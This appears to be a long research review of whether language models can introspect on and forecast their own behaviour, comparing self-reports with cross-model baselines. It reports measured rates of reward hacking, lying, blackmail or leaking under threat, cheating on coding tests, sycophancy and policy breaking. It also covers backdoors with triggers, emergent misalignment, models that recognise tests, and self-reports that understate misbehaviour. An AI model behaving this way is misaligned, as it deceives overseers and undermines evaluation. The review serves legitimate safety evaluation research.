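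If M1 and its sibling predict M1's answers equally well, that doesn't prove M1 failed to introspect. M1 might compute its own answer and report a property of it. The sibling might do the same with *its* own answer and usually be right about M1 because the two models answer alike. To separate the effects of self-simulation and similarity, researchers need prompts that the two models answer differently.

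This limits what Song, Mahowald and Hu's null result can show. Only one of their model families, OLMo-2, included versions with different random starts, and the direct preferences of those versions were so similar that a self-advantage would have been hard to detect. Prompted and direct preferences also matched weakly throughout the grammar test, with correlations no higher than .25. The researchers acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction ability before fine-tuning, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The similarity objection casts doubt on the explanation of the self-advantage but doesn't dispute the accuracy figures.

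### Later evidence for a self-advantage

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, claim that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without any special training. They built Introspect-Bench, which has four tasks:

- **Word prediction:** the model names a particular word of the reply it would write, such as the third.
- **Ethical dilemmas:** the model forecasts how likely it is to choose each of two actions after reasoning at length.
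- **Prompt reconstruction:** the model sees a reply it wrote and picks which of several similar questions produced it.
- **Heads Up:** the model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

The comparison covered about ten models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). However, unlike M2 in Binder and colleagues' experiment, the other models had not been trained on the target's answers. The comparison also averaged over several models, so it doesn't show how well the closest relative predicted the target, even though the group included both GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and three versions of Gemini Flash. Heads Up contributes little, since nearly every model scored above 90%.

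For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for an immediate decision, for a forecast of what it would decide after reasoning, and then for the reasoned decision itself. The forecast was closer to the reasoned decision than the immediate decision was. This might mean that the model had information about where its reasoning would lead, or that a question about careful reasoning prompts a more careful answer. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that the forecasting question spread attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They think this produces a broader analysis, which fits the second explanation.

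Another test compares a model's explanations of its own judgments with explanations from other models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models judge cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their judgments. A separate model then predicted the first model's judgment of a similar case in which one or two facts differed. Given the model's own explanation, the predictor achieved 30% to 36% of the possible improvement. It did slightly worse with an explanation from another model that had reached the same judgment. The gap was small but consistent, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across five families of models, and it appeared even in Gemma 3, which has no hidden reasoning to draw on. But every substitute explanation came from a different family, so an explanation from a more similar model might have helped just as much as the model's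 own.

### Learning to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did include close relatives. They looked for features, which are patterns in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that appear for particular kinds of text. A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for instance, might represent city names. They inserted these features into various models and trained each model to describe them. The table shows how well the descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions, and how well the models described whole activations, which they had not seen in training. Higher scores are better.

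| Model trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B | Relationship | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Post-trained version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Larger sibling | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B also learned faster than Qwen3-8B. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. Faster learning saves money when training models to explain themselves, because reference descriptions are expensive to produce.

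This result is much weaker as evidence of privileged access. The predecessor explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself, and the post-trained version did nearly as well. Li and colleagues also found that a model explained the target better when its activations were more like the target's. Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had to learn to translate the target's activations into their own format as well. When the researchers taught the larger Llama this translation beforehand, its score on new features rose from 63.9 to 74.1. Some of Qwen's slow start may also come from having to learn this translation. The researchers didn't measure how quickly the predecessor learned, which would have been the best test of whether the saving is specific to the model or shared by its whole family.

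In another of their experiments, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to predict how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama's. Without training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time. The gap between the two trained models is large, but Llama is only distantly related to Qwen.

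### Reports that follow a change in behaviour

Better evidence comes from a model whose reports distinguish its current behaviour from that of its earlier version, the most closely related model possible. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, extended Binder and colleagues' changed-behaviour test to make this comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing, using correct explanations of how it behaved before the training. They also penalised it for departing from its original answers, but its behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the training explanations became out of date.

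When the old and new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on refusals. The researchers checked that the new behaviour had not just become easier for any outside model to predict. Even when they replaced all the explanations with ones that described Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

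Guo and colleagues also swapped parts of the model's activations between prompts. Swaps that changed its answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of .89. Self-simulation would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain by general knowledge of how models behave. But the effect disappeared without the penalty, and the researchers trained and tested each model on only one kind of task.

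Other studies have found no self-advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of behaviours, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each to predict whether such edits would change its own behaviour or the other's. Both became much better at this, but neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

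Karvonen and colleagues compared nearly the same two models as Li and colleagues but got the opposite result. One likely reason is that the studies asked different kinds of question. In the hint experiment, the model had to predict a single letter, which it could compute before replying. Karvonen and colleagues asked how often a behaviour occurred over many full-length replies, which a model can't work out in one step. This explanation fits the sycophancy results less well, because Binder and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own answers there, even though the answers were short.

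Models also seem to have no special advantage in predicting whether their own answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, after training, was better than Llama3-70B at predicting which of Llama3-70B's answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B was the stronger model, and presumably did better because it could answer more of the questions itself.

### What a self-advantage on one answer shows

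A fine-tuned model can probably use some of the same computation to answer a question and to predict its answer. The best evidence for this comes from the tests in which behaviour changed, because memorised facts about the old behaviour would have led the model to predict that behaviour instead. It is unclear how private this ability is, since a closely related model could often predict the first model's answer by predicting its own.

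Researchers also disagree about whether a model's ability to predict its own answers better than another model can should be called introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that a model which simulates its own reply could have privileged access, but see no sign that it represents its own processing. Lindsey takes a similar view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require awareness of how they work.

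For an evaluator, the more serious limitation is that these tests mostly have a model predict its answer to a single prompt, not how often it behaves a certain way. Suppose two models each give way to an insistent user in 30 of 100 conversations. The first can correctly predict whether it would give way in any conversation it is shown, by simulating it, but answers "never" when asked how often it gives way in general. The second correctly reports its 30% rate but can't tell in which conversations it will give way, so its best guess each time is that it will hold firm. The first model would score 100% on single answers and the second 70%, but only the second could tell the evaluator how often it gives way.

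An evaluator who has all 100 conversations can run the first model on them and count what it does, so there is no need to show it the conversations and count its forecasts. Binder and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use. Practice on single answers also may not teach a model its general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its own behavioural record taught it only narrow self-predictions.

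Forecasts would be most valuable where running the model is expensive or dangerous, such as on a week-long task with access to a company's computers. The model's behaviour on such a task would depend on thousands of steps, each affected by what happened before. The models in the original experiment failed at a simpler forecast, predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write.

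## Whether a model can forecast its own behaviour across situations

Blandfort and Pawar ran the largest test so far of whether models can predict how often they behave in a certain way across many situations. Their September 2026 study compares fifteen ways of predicting a model's behaviour, some of which don't query the model.

The study has nine evaluations and twelve entries from six labs. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other six entries are three stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without step-by-step reasoning.

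### Conditions, rates and noise

Each evaluation has several conditions, and the researchers measure the rate of a behaviour in each one. For sycophancy, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model gives way. In an evaluation of demographic bias, each condition combines a type of decision, such as a loan, with a type of applicant.

A prediction method gives one number for each condition, and its score is the correlation between those numbers and the measured rates. As in the questionnaire studies, a method can score well even if its numbers are too high or too low overall. A method that always gives the same number scores zero. Blandfort and Pawar used one set of conditions to choose their question wordings, wrote down 13 expected results, and then scored the methods once on a separate set. Nine expectations held fully and one held in part.

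Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain noise. The sycophancy evaluation has at most 20 usable questions per subject, so if a model's true rate is 30%, chance will typically move the measured rate by about 10 percentage points. The researchers simulated repeated measurements and calculated how strongly the repeats correlated. The square root of that correlation is the noise ceiling, *c*, which is the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect to reach. If repeats correlate at .81, for example, the ceiling is .90. The researchers left out any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about .71, where more than half of the variation was noise.

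Llama-3.3-70B's sycophancy illustrates how the methods compare. The model reported a rate of 0% for every subject, and this self-report scored zero. When the researchers showed it the exact test questions and asked it to predict what it would do on each, the averages of its predictions correlated with its real rates at .20. The average rates at which the *other* models gave way in each subject correlated with Llama's real rates at .37.

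### What asking the model adds

The table shows the average results over all the models and evaluations.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | .19 |
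| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | .28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | .24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | .28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | .35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Cross-model mean | .53 |

More information improved the predictions, but it helped just as much with the generic-agent question, which asks about AI agents in general instead of "you". If a model had knowledge specific to itself, the original question should predict its behaviour better. The original question did slightly worse when the model saw the exact items, though the difference could easily be chance. The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted the target's behaviour better than its own answers did.

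The generic question's lead in the first two rows is less reliable. Blandfort and Pawar repeated that comparison on the small models with descriptions rewritten in the third person, so that "you" appeared only in the final question, if at all. Both versions then did about equally badly, scoring .07 and .06. It is safer to conclude that asking about "you" adds nothing than that asking about AI agents works better.

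The outside analyst might have done better only because Claude Sonnet 4 is good at reading records. To check this, the researchers had six models each predict behaviour from their own record and from the records of the other five. The correlations averaged .24 for a model's own record and .25 for the others' records, so models predicted no better from their own records.

Earlier studies mostly lacked controls like these. For instance, Slama and colleagues found that models' advice about donations followed their own stated preferences very closely. Some of that match may come from preferences that most AI assistants share. If so, another model's answers would have predicted the advice nearly as well.

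The cross-model mean is the best predictor in the table, but an evaluator can use it only after somebody has run the same test on other models. Self-reports are most tempting when no such test exists. The nearest substitute that needs no measurements, the average of other models' self-reports from a description, reached only .10. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the cross-model mean to separate shared from individual behaviour, and don't require self-reports to beat it.

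They also tried running each model on imitation scenarios that another model had written from a description of the test. This was the most expensive method and averaged only .14. But it reached .56, the best result of any method, on one evaluation, which tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, leaking or letting someone die when its goals or continued operation are under threat. Giving the scenario writer the real test material made the result worse, apparently because the new scenarios copied the format of the emails but rarely recreated the pressure.

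### How much there is to know about one model

A model can't show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike, since a general account of AI assistants would already predict its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to one model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*_pool / *c*)²

Here *r*_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the cross-model mean. Dividing *r*_pool by *c* corrects for noise. Squaring the result gives the share of the variation that the other models account for, and the rest is specific to this model.

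In the reward hacking evaluation, the rate is how often a model picks an exam answer that it believes is wrong but that earns the most points. The average *r*_pool was .89. Dividing this by an illustrative ceiling of .94 gives about .95, and squaring the result gives about .90, which leaves a model-specific share of about .10. Models tend to choose these answers in much the same subjects, so self-knowledge has little left to explain.

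The share was lowest for exam accuracy (about .04) and highest for an airline customer service test (about .97), in which a simulated customer pushes the model to make bookings or changes that the airline's policy forbids. The next table compares results across the nine evaluations. Both prediction columns are for models that had seen the test items.

| Behaviour | About itself | About AI agents | Cross-model mean |
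|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | .29 | .38 | .89 |
| Exam accuracy | .43 | .40 | .83 |
| Lying under pressure | .20 | .37 | .73 |
| Sycophancy | .37 | .43 | .67 |
| Misusing a forbidden tool under pressure | .06 | .43 | .46 |
| Airline agent: passing the customer to a human | .22 | .02 | .38 |
| Demographic bias | .26 | .26 | .31 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | .18 | .27 | .30 |
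| Airline agent: breaking policy | .11 | −.09 | −.09 |

The demographic bias test is more informative about self-knowledge than the airline policy test. In the airline test, other models' behaviour is useless for predicting the target's, which should make self-knowledge easier to detect. But that test has only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of each task, so a poor forecast may just mean that long conversations are hard to predict. The demographic bias test has 33 conditions and a model-specific share of about .76, and the models saw everything relevant. They did equally well whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents.

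The formula gives an upper limit on what a model could report, because a model might have stable quirks that no process inside it could put into words. The share also depends on which other models are in the pool. This pool spans six labs and includes only a few related models, such as two Llama models. If every model in it were closely related to the target, the cross-model mean might explain more, which would shrink the estimated share.

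### Whose behaviour the answers describe

Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions about itself with every model's measured behaviour. Predictions based on self-knowledge should match a model's own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. When the models could see the test items, their predictions correlated at .27 with their own behaviour and at .25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of .02.

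A small signal remained after one control, a partial correlation, which removes whatever the cross-model mean can explain from both the predictions and the measured rates, then correlates what is left. This correlation was .04 for direct self-reports, which is indistinguishable from zero, and .12 for predictions made with the items in view (95% confidence interval .05 to .20). Most of the signal in those predictions came from demographic bias and sycophancy.

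This could be self-knowledge, but a careful reader of the questions might also notice something that the average of this pool missed. A stricter check on the small models used the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents. If that difference reflected self-knowledge, it should be larger where the model's behaviour is further from the average. With the items in view, the correlations between the two were −.03 and .05 in two versions of the wording, neither distinguishable from zero.

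Another result hints at self-simulation, the process that may explain successful forecasts of single answers. When a model predicted how another, named model would do on exam questions, its predictions matched its own accuracy slightly better than the other model's (.28 against .21). It had probably begun to answer the questions itself, so its own difficulties affected its predictions. Those difficulties are arguably a kind of private information, but the model used that information even when asked about another model. The effect also appeared only in the conditions used to develop the study, and the self-advantage on exam accuracy in those conditions mostly disappeared in the final test.

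### A flattering shift

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted less bad behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, the rates they gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description and 9 points lower when they could see the test items. They rated their own exam accuracy 7 points higher than that of AI agents, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves a little less weight than the planned comparisons.

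Models often seem to treat "would you" as a question about policy and answer that they would not, giving a rate of exactly zero. When asked about AI agents instead, the same models estimate a frequency and mention, for example, that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a confident user. Spelling out the bad behaviour can make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% once the question explained that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

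Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question, with the test items included, as the best calibrated way of asking. It reduces the average understatement from 9 points to 2, but the typical error hardly changes, at 24 points compared with 23 when models are asked about themselves. When models had only a description of the reward hacking test, their self-reports were on average 2 points too low, while their answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. The generic question therefore helps avoid false reassurance, but it doesn't make an individual forecast more accurate.

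### Stronger models

It is unclear whether more capable models predict their own behaviour better. Blandfort and Pawar compared the stronger and weaker models on four evaluations that don't involve long tasks, and found a difference of only .02 in how well self-reports predicted behaviour. The confidence interval runs from −.12 to .17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of .48), but with so few entries, this could be due to chance.

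The improvements that did appear weren't specific to the model. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score for predicting itself by .06 and its score on the generic question by .26. The stronger models' forecasts also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. This is what one would expect if the stronger models understood AI assistants and the test questions better. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 already have successors, for which the result may not hold.

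### Training a model on its own record

If models lack this knowledge, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions about their behaviour. In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was its measured rate, such as 83.

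The researchers then tested whether the models could predict their own bias towards answering "yes". Models often endorse a behaviour more readily when endorsing it means saying "yes" rather than "no", and the size of this gap varies by model. On kinds of question absent from the training, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps rose from .76 to .95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −.17 to .72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

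However, the same weights produce both a model's self-descriptions and its behaviour, so training that changes one can change the other. Qwen2.5-72B's gaps moved by about 12 percentage points on average during the training. Afterwards, its predictions correlated at .95 with its old behaviour, which it had learned from the record, but at only .85 with its new behaviour. The researchers could measure the model again and retrain it on the new record, but that might change its behaviour again. Repeating this would work only if the model's descriptions and behaviour eventually settled into agreement.

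Gemma almost reached that point in one round, because its gaps moved by only 5 points. Llama-3.3-70B's moved by 27, the most of the four. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama partly described its old behaviour, but the correlations they report are higher for its new behaviour (.93) than for its old (.74), so it is unclear what happened.

Penalising changes to the original behaviour, as Guo and colleagues did, may ease the problem. In their tests on single answers, even a very light penalty was enough. Without one, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Nobody has yet shown that this works for rates across many situations.

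Training can also make self-reports look better without improving self-knowledge. After fine-tuning, Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias improved by .41. But the cross-model mean also became better at predicting Gemma, by .12, because Gemma had begun to behave more like other models. Subtracting this leaves a gain of .29, which may reflect what Gemma learned about itself. Its self-reports on sycophancy and exam accuracy did not improve consistently.

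Training models to predict single answers transferred even less. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the type of training used in the original self-prediction experiment, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its rates of behaviour only went from .18 to .19. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 34% to 70%, and its correlation from .13 to .20.

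The researchers suggest that a model computes something about its next answer while it reads a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report what is already there. The rate of a behaviour across many situations may not be present in its activations at any one moment. Training would then have to teach the model that rate as a memorised fact, which would explain why the gains are so narrow. This is a plausible guess that the researchers haven't tested. They could test it by looking in a model's activations for a signal that predicts its rates but doesn't affect its answers.

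### Evidence from other studies

There appears to be no direct replication yet, but two studies from August 2026 address similar questions. Both focus mainly on particular prompts, so they are a weaker test of knowledge about general tendencies.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would alter their answer. They compared each model's predictions with a simple rule that used the model's overall record but ignored the specific prompt. The models did somewhat better than this rule but made surprising mistakes. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for one task would use at least one of a list of standard functions, but only one of its five attempts did.

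Training improved the overall scores of three smaller models. But when Zeng and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to predict each other, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage in predicting themselves on one type of question. Zeng and colleagues think that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself.

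In the other study, Karvonen and colleagues found no self-advantage. Their trained models also did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training for the task and had only read the conversation. An evaluator with a capable outside model would have gained little from asking the target.

### What the tests could have missed

All nine evaluations are public, so the models may have seen the material in training. That should have made forecasting easier, which makes the poor results more convincing. But familiarity might also make models behave more alike, which would make the cross-model mean look like a better predictor than it is.

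The safest models pose a bigger problem, because a correlation can't be calculated when the measured rate never changes. The researchers therefore had to leave out nine combinations of model and evaluation in which the model never misbehaved in any test condition. Some self-reports that they couldn't score were correct. Every model denied that it would ever misuse a forbidden tool, and GPT-5.5 never did so in the tests. But models that often misused the tool gave the same denial, so it couldn't be used to tell safe models from unsafe ones. In the combinations that could be scored, self-reported rates were too low by an average of 42 points.

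Some of those perfect records may also be misleading. A model that recognises a test might behave well only for the test, and Blandfort and Pawar had no way to detect this. In that case, the measured rate would be a poor guide to ordinary use, and a model that described its ordinary behaviour honestly would be scored as inaccurate. They also can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate concealment. They tried a survey technique in which a model says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, so that it never has to admit to a particular one, but this revealed no hidden self-knowledge.

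Even the cross-model mean missed the actual rate by an average of 18 points, compared with 25 for self-reports from a description. The error can be far larger for an unusual model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports results for five models on impossible coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while there was no cheating in 240 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Averaging the other four models' rates would give a forecast of 55% for Opus 5.5, whereas Sonnet 5.5's rate alone would give the correct forecast of zero.

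## Whether models can describe tendencies that training gave them

Blandfort and Pawar tested tendencies that models already had, and nobody can say exactly which parts of training produced them. Other researchers give a model a new tendency by fine-tuning it on many examples of a behaviour, then ask it in a fresh conversation what it tends to do. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the tendency. The examples never describe the behaviour in words, so the model can't repeat a description from them. If the tendency is unusual, a model that relies on general knowledge of AI assistants will answer wrongly.

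### Risky choices and insecure code

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Tell me about yourself*. They trained some models to choose risky options over safe ones, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, but did not label the risky option in any example. They trained other models to write code with security flaws, or to steer a user into saying a secret word such as "ring" without the user noticing. The models could often describe what they had learned to do without any examples in the prompt.

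Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models from Google and Alibaba. They directly asked a model to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety, rate the security of its code from 0 to 100, or pick from a list the word it wanted the user to say. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' answers matched the new tendency 100% of the time for risk, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for two secret words.

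These percentages need a comparison with models that lack this training, since a model might call itself a risk-taker without it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made such a comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned the models on insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects too. This is called emergent misalignment. The models then rated themselves on six scales, such as harmless to harmful. In one version of the test, they answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait, so they never had to call themselves harmful outright.

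On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained models rated their own misalignment at about .04, compared with an average of .36 after training on insecure code and .62 after training on wrong trivia. The models' actual harmfulness rose in the same order, from .07 to .39 and .71. General knowledge of AI assistants would not produce this pattern, because most assistants are not harmful and the training examples never mentioned harm.

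Results are weaker for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks when the trigger was present and to play safe otherwise, and reported that the models had some success in saying whether they had a backdoor. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, could not reproduce this with Google's Gemma 3 12B. Their trained model followed the trigger almost perfectly in new examples, but answered questions about the backdoor less accurately than the original model, which had no backdoor. The two studies used different models, so the first result may still be right, but it is evidently fragile.

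Naming the trigger is harder still. Betley and colleagues showed a model the kind of reply that the trigger produces, asked it to write a prompt that would lead to that reply, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which the model sees only a request without the trigger and has to state the trigger. This is closer to an evaluator's position, since an evaluator who has never seen the hidden behaviour has no example to show the model.

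### Preferences made of random numbers

"Risk or safety?" has only two possible answers, and a broad tendency gives a model little to describe. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They took 100 well-known characters and gave each one a different kind of decision, so that Macbeth always chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character picked the option with the higher score:

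score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the value of an attribute on a common scale. If Macbeth's weights were −60 for floor area and 90 for ceiling height, he would want a small flat with high ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples never mentioned the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the reported and estimated weights.

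| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the model used, with the random weights behind its training | .84 | .87 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports, with the weights it used | .54 | .50 |
| Untrained model's reports, with the same weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports after practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |

Common sense can't explain the second row. A model that assumes people like large flats will be right about some characters and wrong about as many others, because a random weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Its guesses should have a correlation of around zero with the true weights. Fine-tuning had not completely replaced the models' old tastes, and what remained of them might have made guessing easier, so Plunkett and colleagues checked for this. The untrained models' results show that the old tastes made very little difference.

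For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The models' correlation came close to the highest found in people who report such weights, which is about .80.

The gain also carried over to choices that the fine-tuning had not touched, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. For these choices, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging, since the models' preferences here came from ordinary training. But these weights were not random, so common sense could again have helped the models guess them. A model that assumes Valjean is short of money will choose the cheaper cereal and will also say that price matters. Another model with the same assumption might describe the first model's weights equally well, but one would have to ask it to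 find out. The new choices also had the same format as the old ones, so the result doesn't show whether practice would improve reports about lying or sycophancy.

### A stored description

Plunkett and colleagues accept that their models may only have been recalling a stored self-description, a possibility that Singh and colleagues raise. For example, fine-tuning a model on risky choices might make it choose risky options and separately store the self-description "I take risks". If such a model later stopped taking risks, it would still claim to take them.

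In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem causal bypassing, because the training affects the report without acting through the tendency. They quote Betley and colleagues, who acknowledged that their results might come from introspection or from the same training data separately producing the tendency and the report.

Morris and Plunkett argue that the difference matters in unfamiliar situations, even if an evaluator might not care about it as long as the report is correct. Training can't store a fact about every situation a model will meet, but a report that depends on the tendency itself could remain accurate when the situation changes. The difference also matters when a developer retrains a model and wants its self-description to stay accurate.

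Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned models to be harmful, then fine-tuned them again on correct trivia answers or secure code. Among the trivia models, average harmfulness fell only from .71 to .43, but self-ratings of harmfulness fell from .62 to .14. The full-sized GPT-4.1 recovered well, so the gap came mainly from the two smaller versions, which described themselves as nearly harmless but still often gave harmful replies.

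Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, which could stay harmful even after the typical reply had improved. Across all 15 models, self-ratings still correlated strongly with harmfulness, at .79. The researchers conclude that asking a model can give informative signals about its safety. That seems right for models that have just been through harmful training. It is less convincing after someone has tried to repair a model, when a developer would most want to know whether the repair had worked.

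The gap doesn't prove that the models were recalling a stored fact, since the second round of training could have changed the self-ratings through a separate mechanism. Researchers have to look at what fine-tuning changes inside the model to tell these explanations apart.

### One direction for behaviour and report

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the activations and passes them on. Researchers often fine-tune a model by leaving its weights alone and training a small add-on, called an adapter. The smallest possible adapter, attached to one layer, changes that layer's output from *W***x** to

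*W***x** + *c*(**a** · **x**)**b**

where **x** is the layer's input, *W* its original weights and *c* a constant. The product **a** · **x** is a single number. So whatever the text is about, the adapter can only push the activations along one fixed direction, **b**, by a larger or smaller amount.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that this was enough to produce nearly all of the self-description. They then removed the adapter and added the same steering vector for every input. The table shows how often the models' answers about themselves matched the tendency.

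| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Constant push extracted from that adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Constant push trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A push of the same strength for every question works about as well as full fine-tuning on the first two tendencies and not much worse on the secret words. This result is more informative than the finding of a single direction, which is expected because the adapter can only use one.

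The directions for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the push for one tendency and asked about the other, the answers matched only 10% to 22% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to activate a model's general ability to describe itself. The researchers suggest it may give the model a separate persona for each subject.

Wang and colleagues had already found a single direction for risk. Their adapter pushed the activations in almost the same direction whether the model was reading a gamble or a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. When they translated the direction for a cautious model into words, the top results included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. They think the model already had a representation of caution, and that fine-tuning pushes it towards that representation all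 the time.

If this explanation is right, the model can report its tendency without introspection or a stored fact about itself. A constant push towards the concept of risk would make risky options more attractive and would also make "risk" a more likely answer to a one-word question. Because the push would cause both the behaviour and the report, removing it would remove both, which would make the report more dependable than one based on a stored fact. But the model might be just as likely to mention risk when asked about someone else. The generic-agent question could test this, because a model with such a push should also overestimate how often other AI agents take risks.

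### Whether choice and report share a computation

One constant push can't explain Plunkett and colleagues' results, because the models had to learn 500 different weights and apply the right five for each character. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated that experiment on open models, which made it possible to look for the source of the reports.

The researchers first tracked the models during fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated with the intended weights at .82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only .25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were .92 and .83, although the researchers had not trained it to report its weights. Smaller Qwen models learned the choices just as well but never learned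 to report them. Reports from the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

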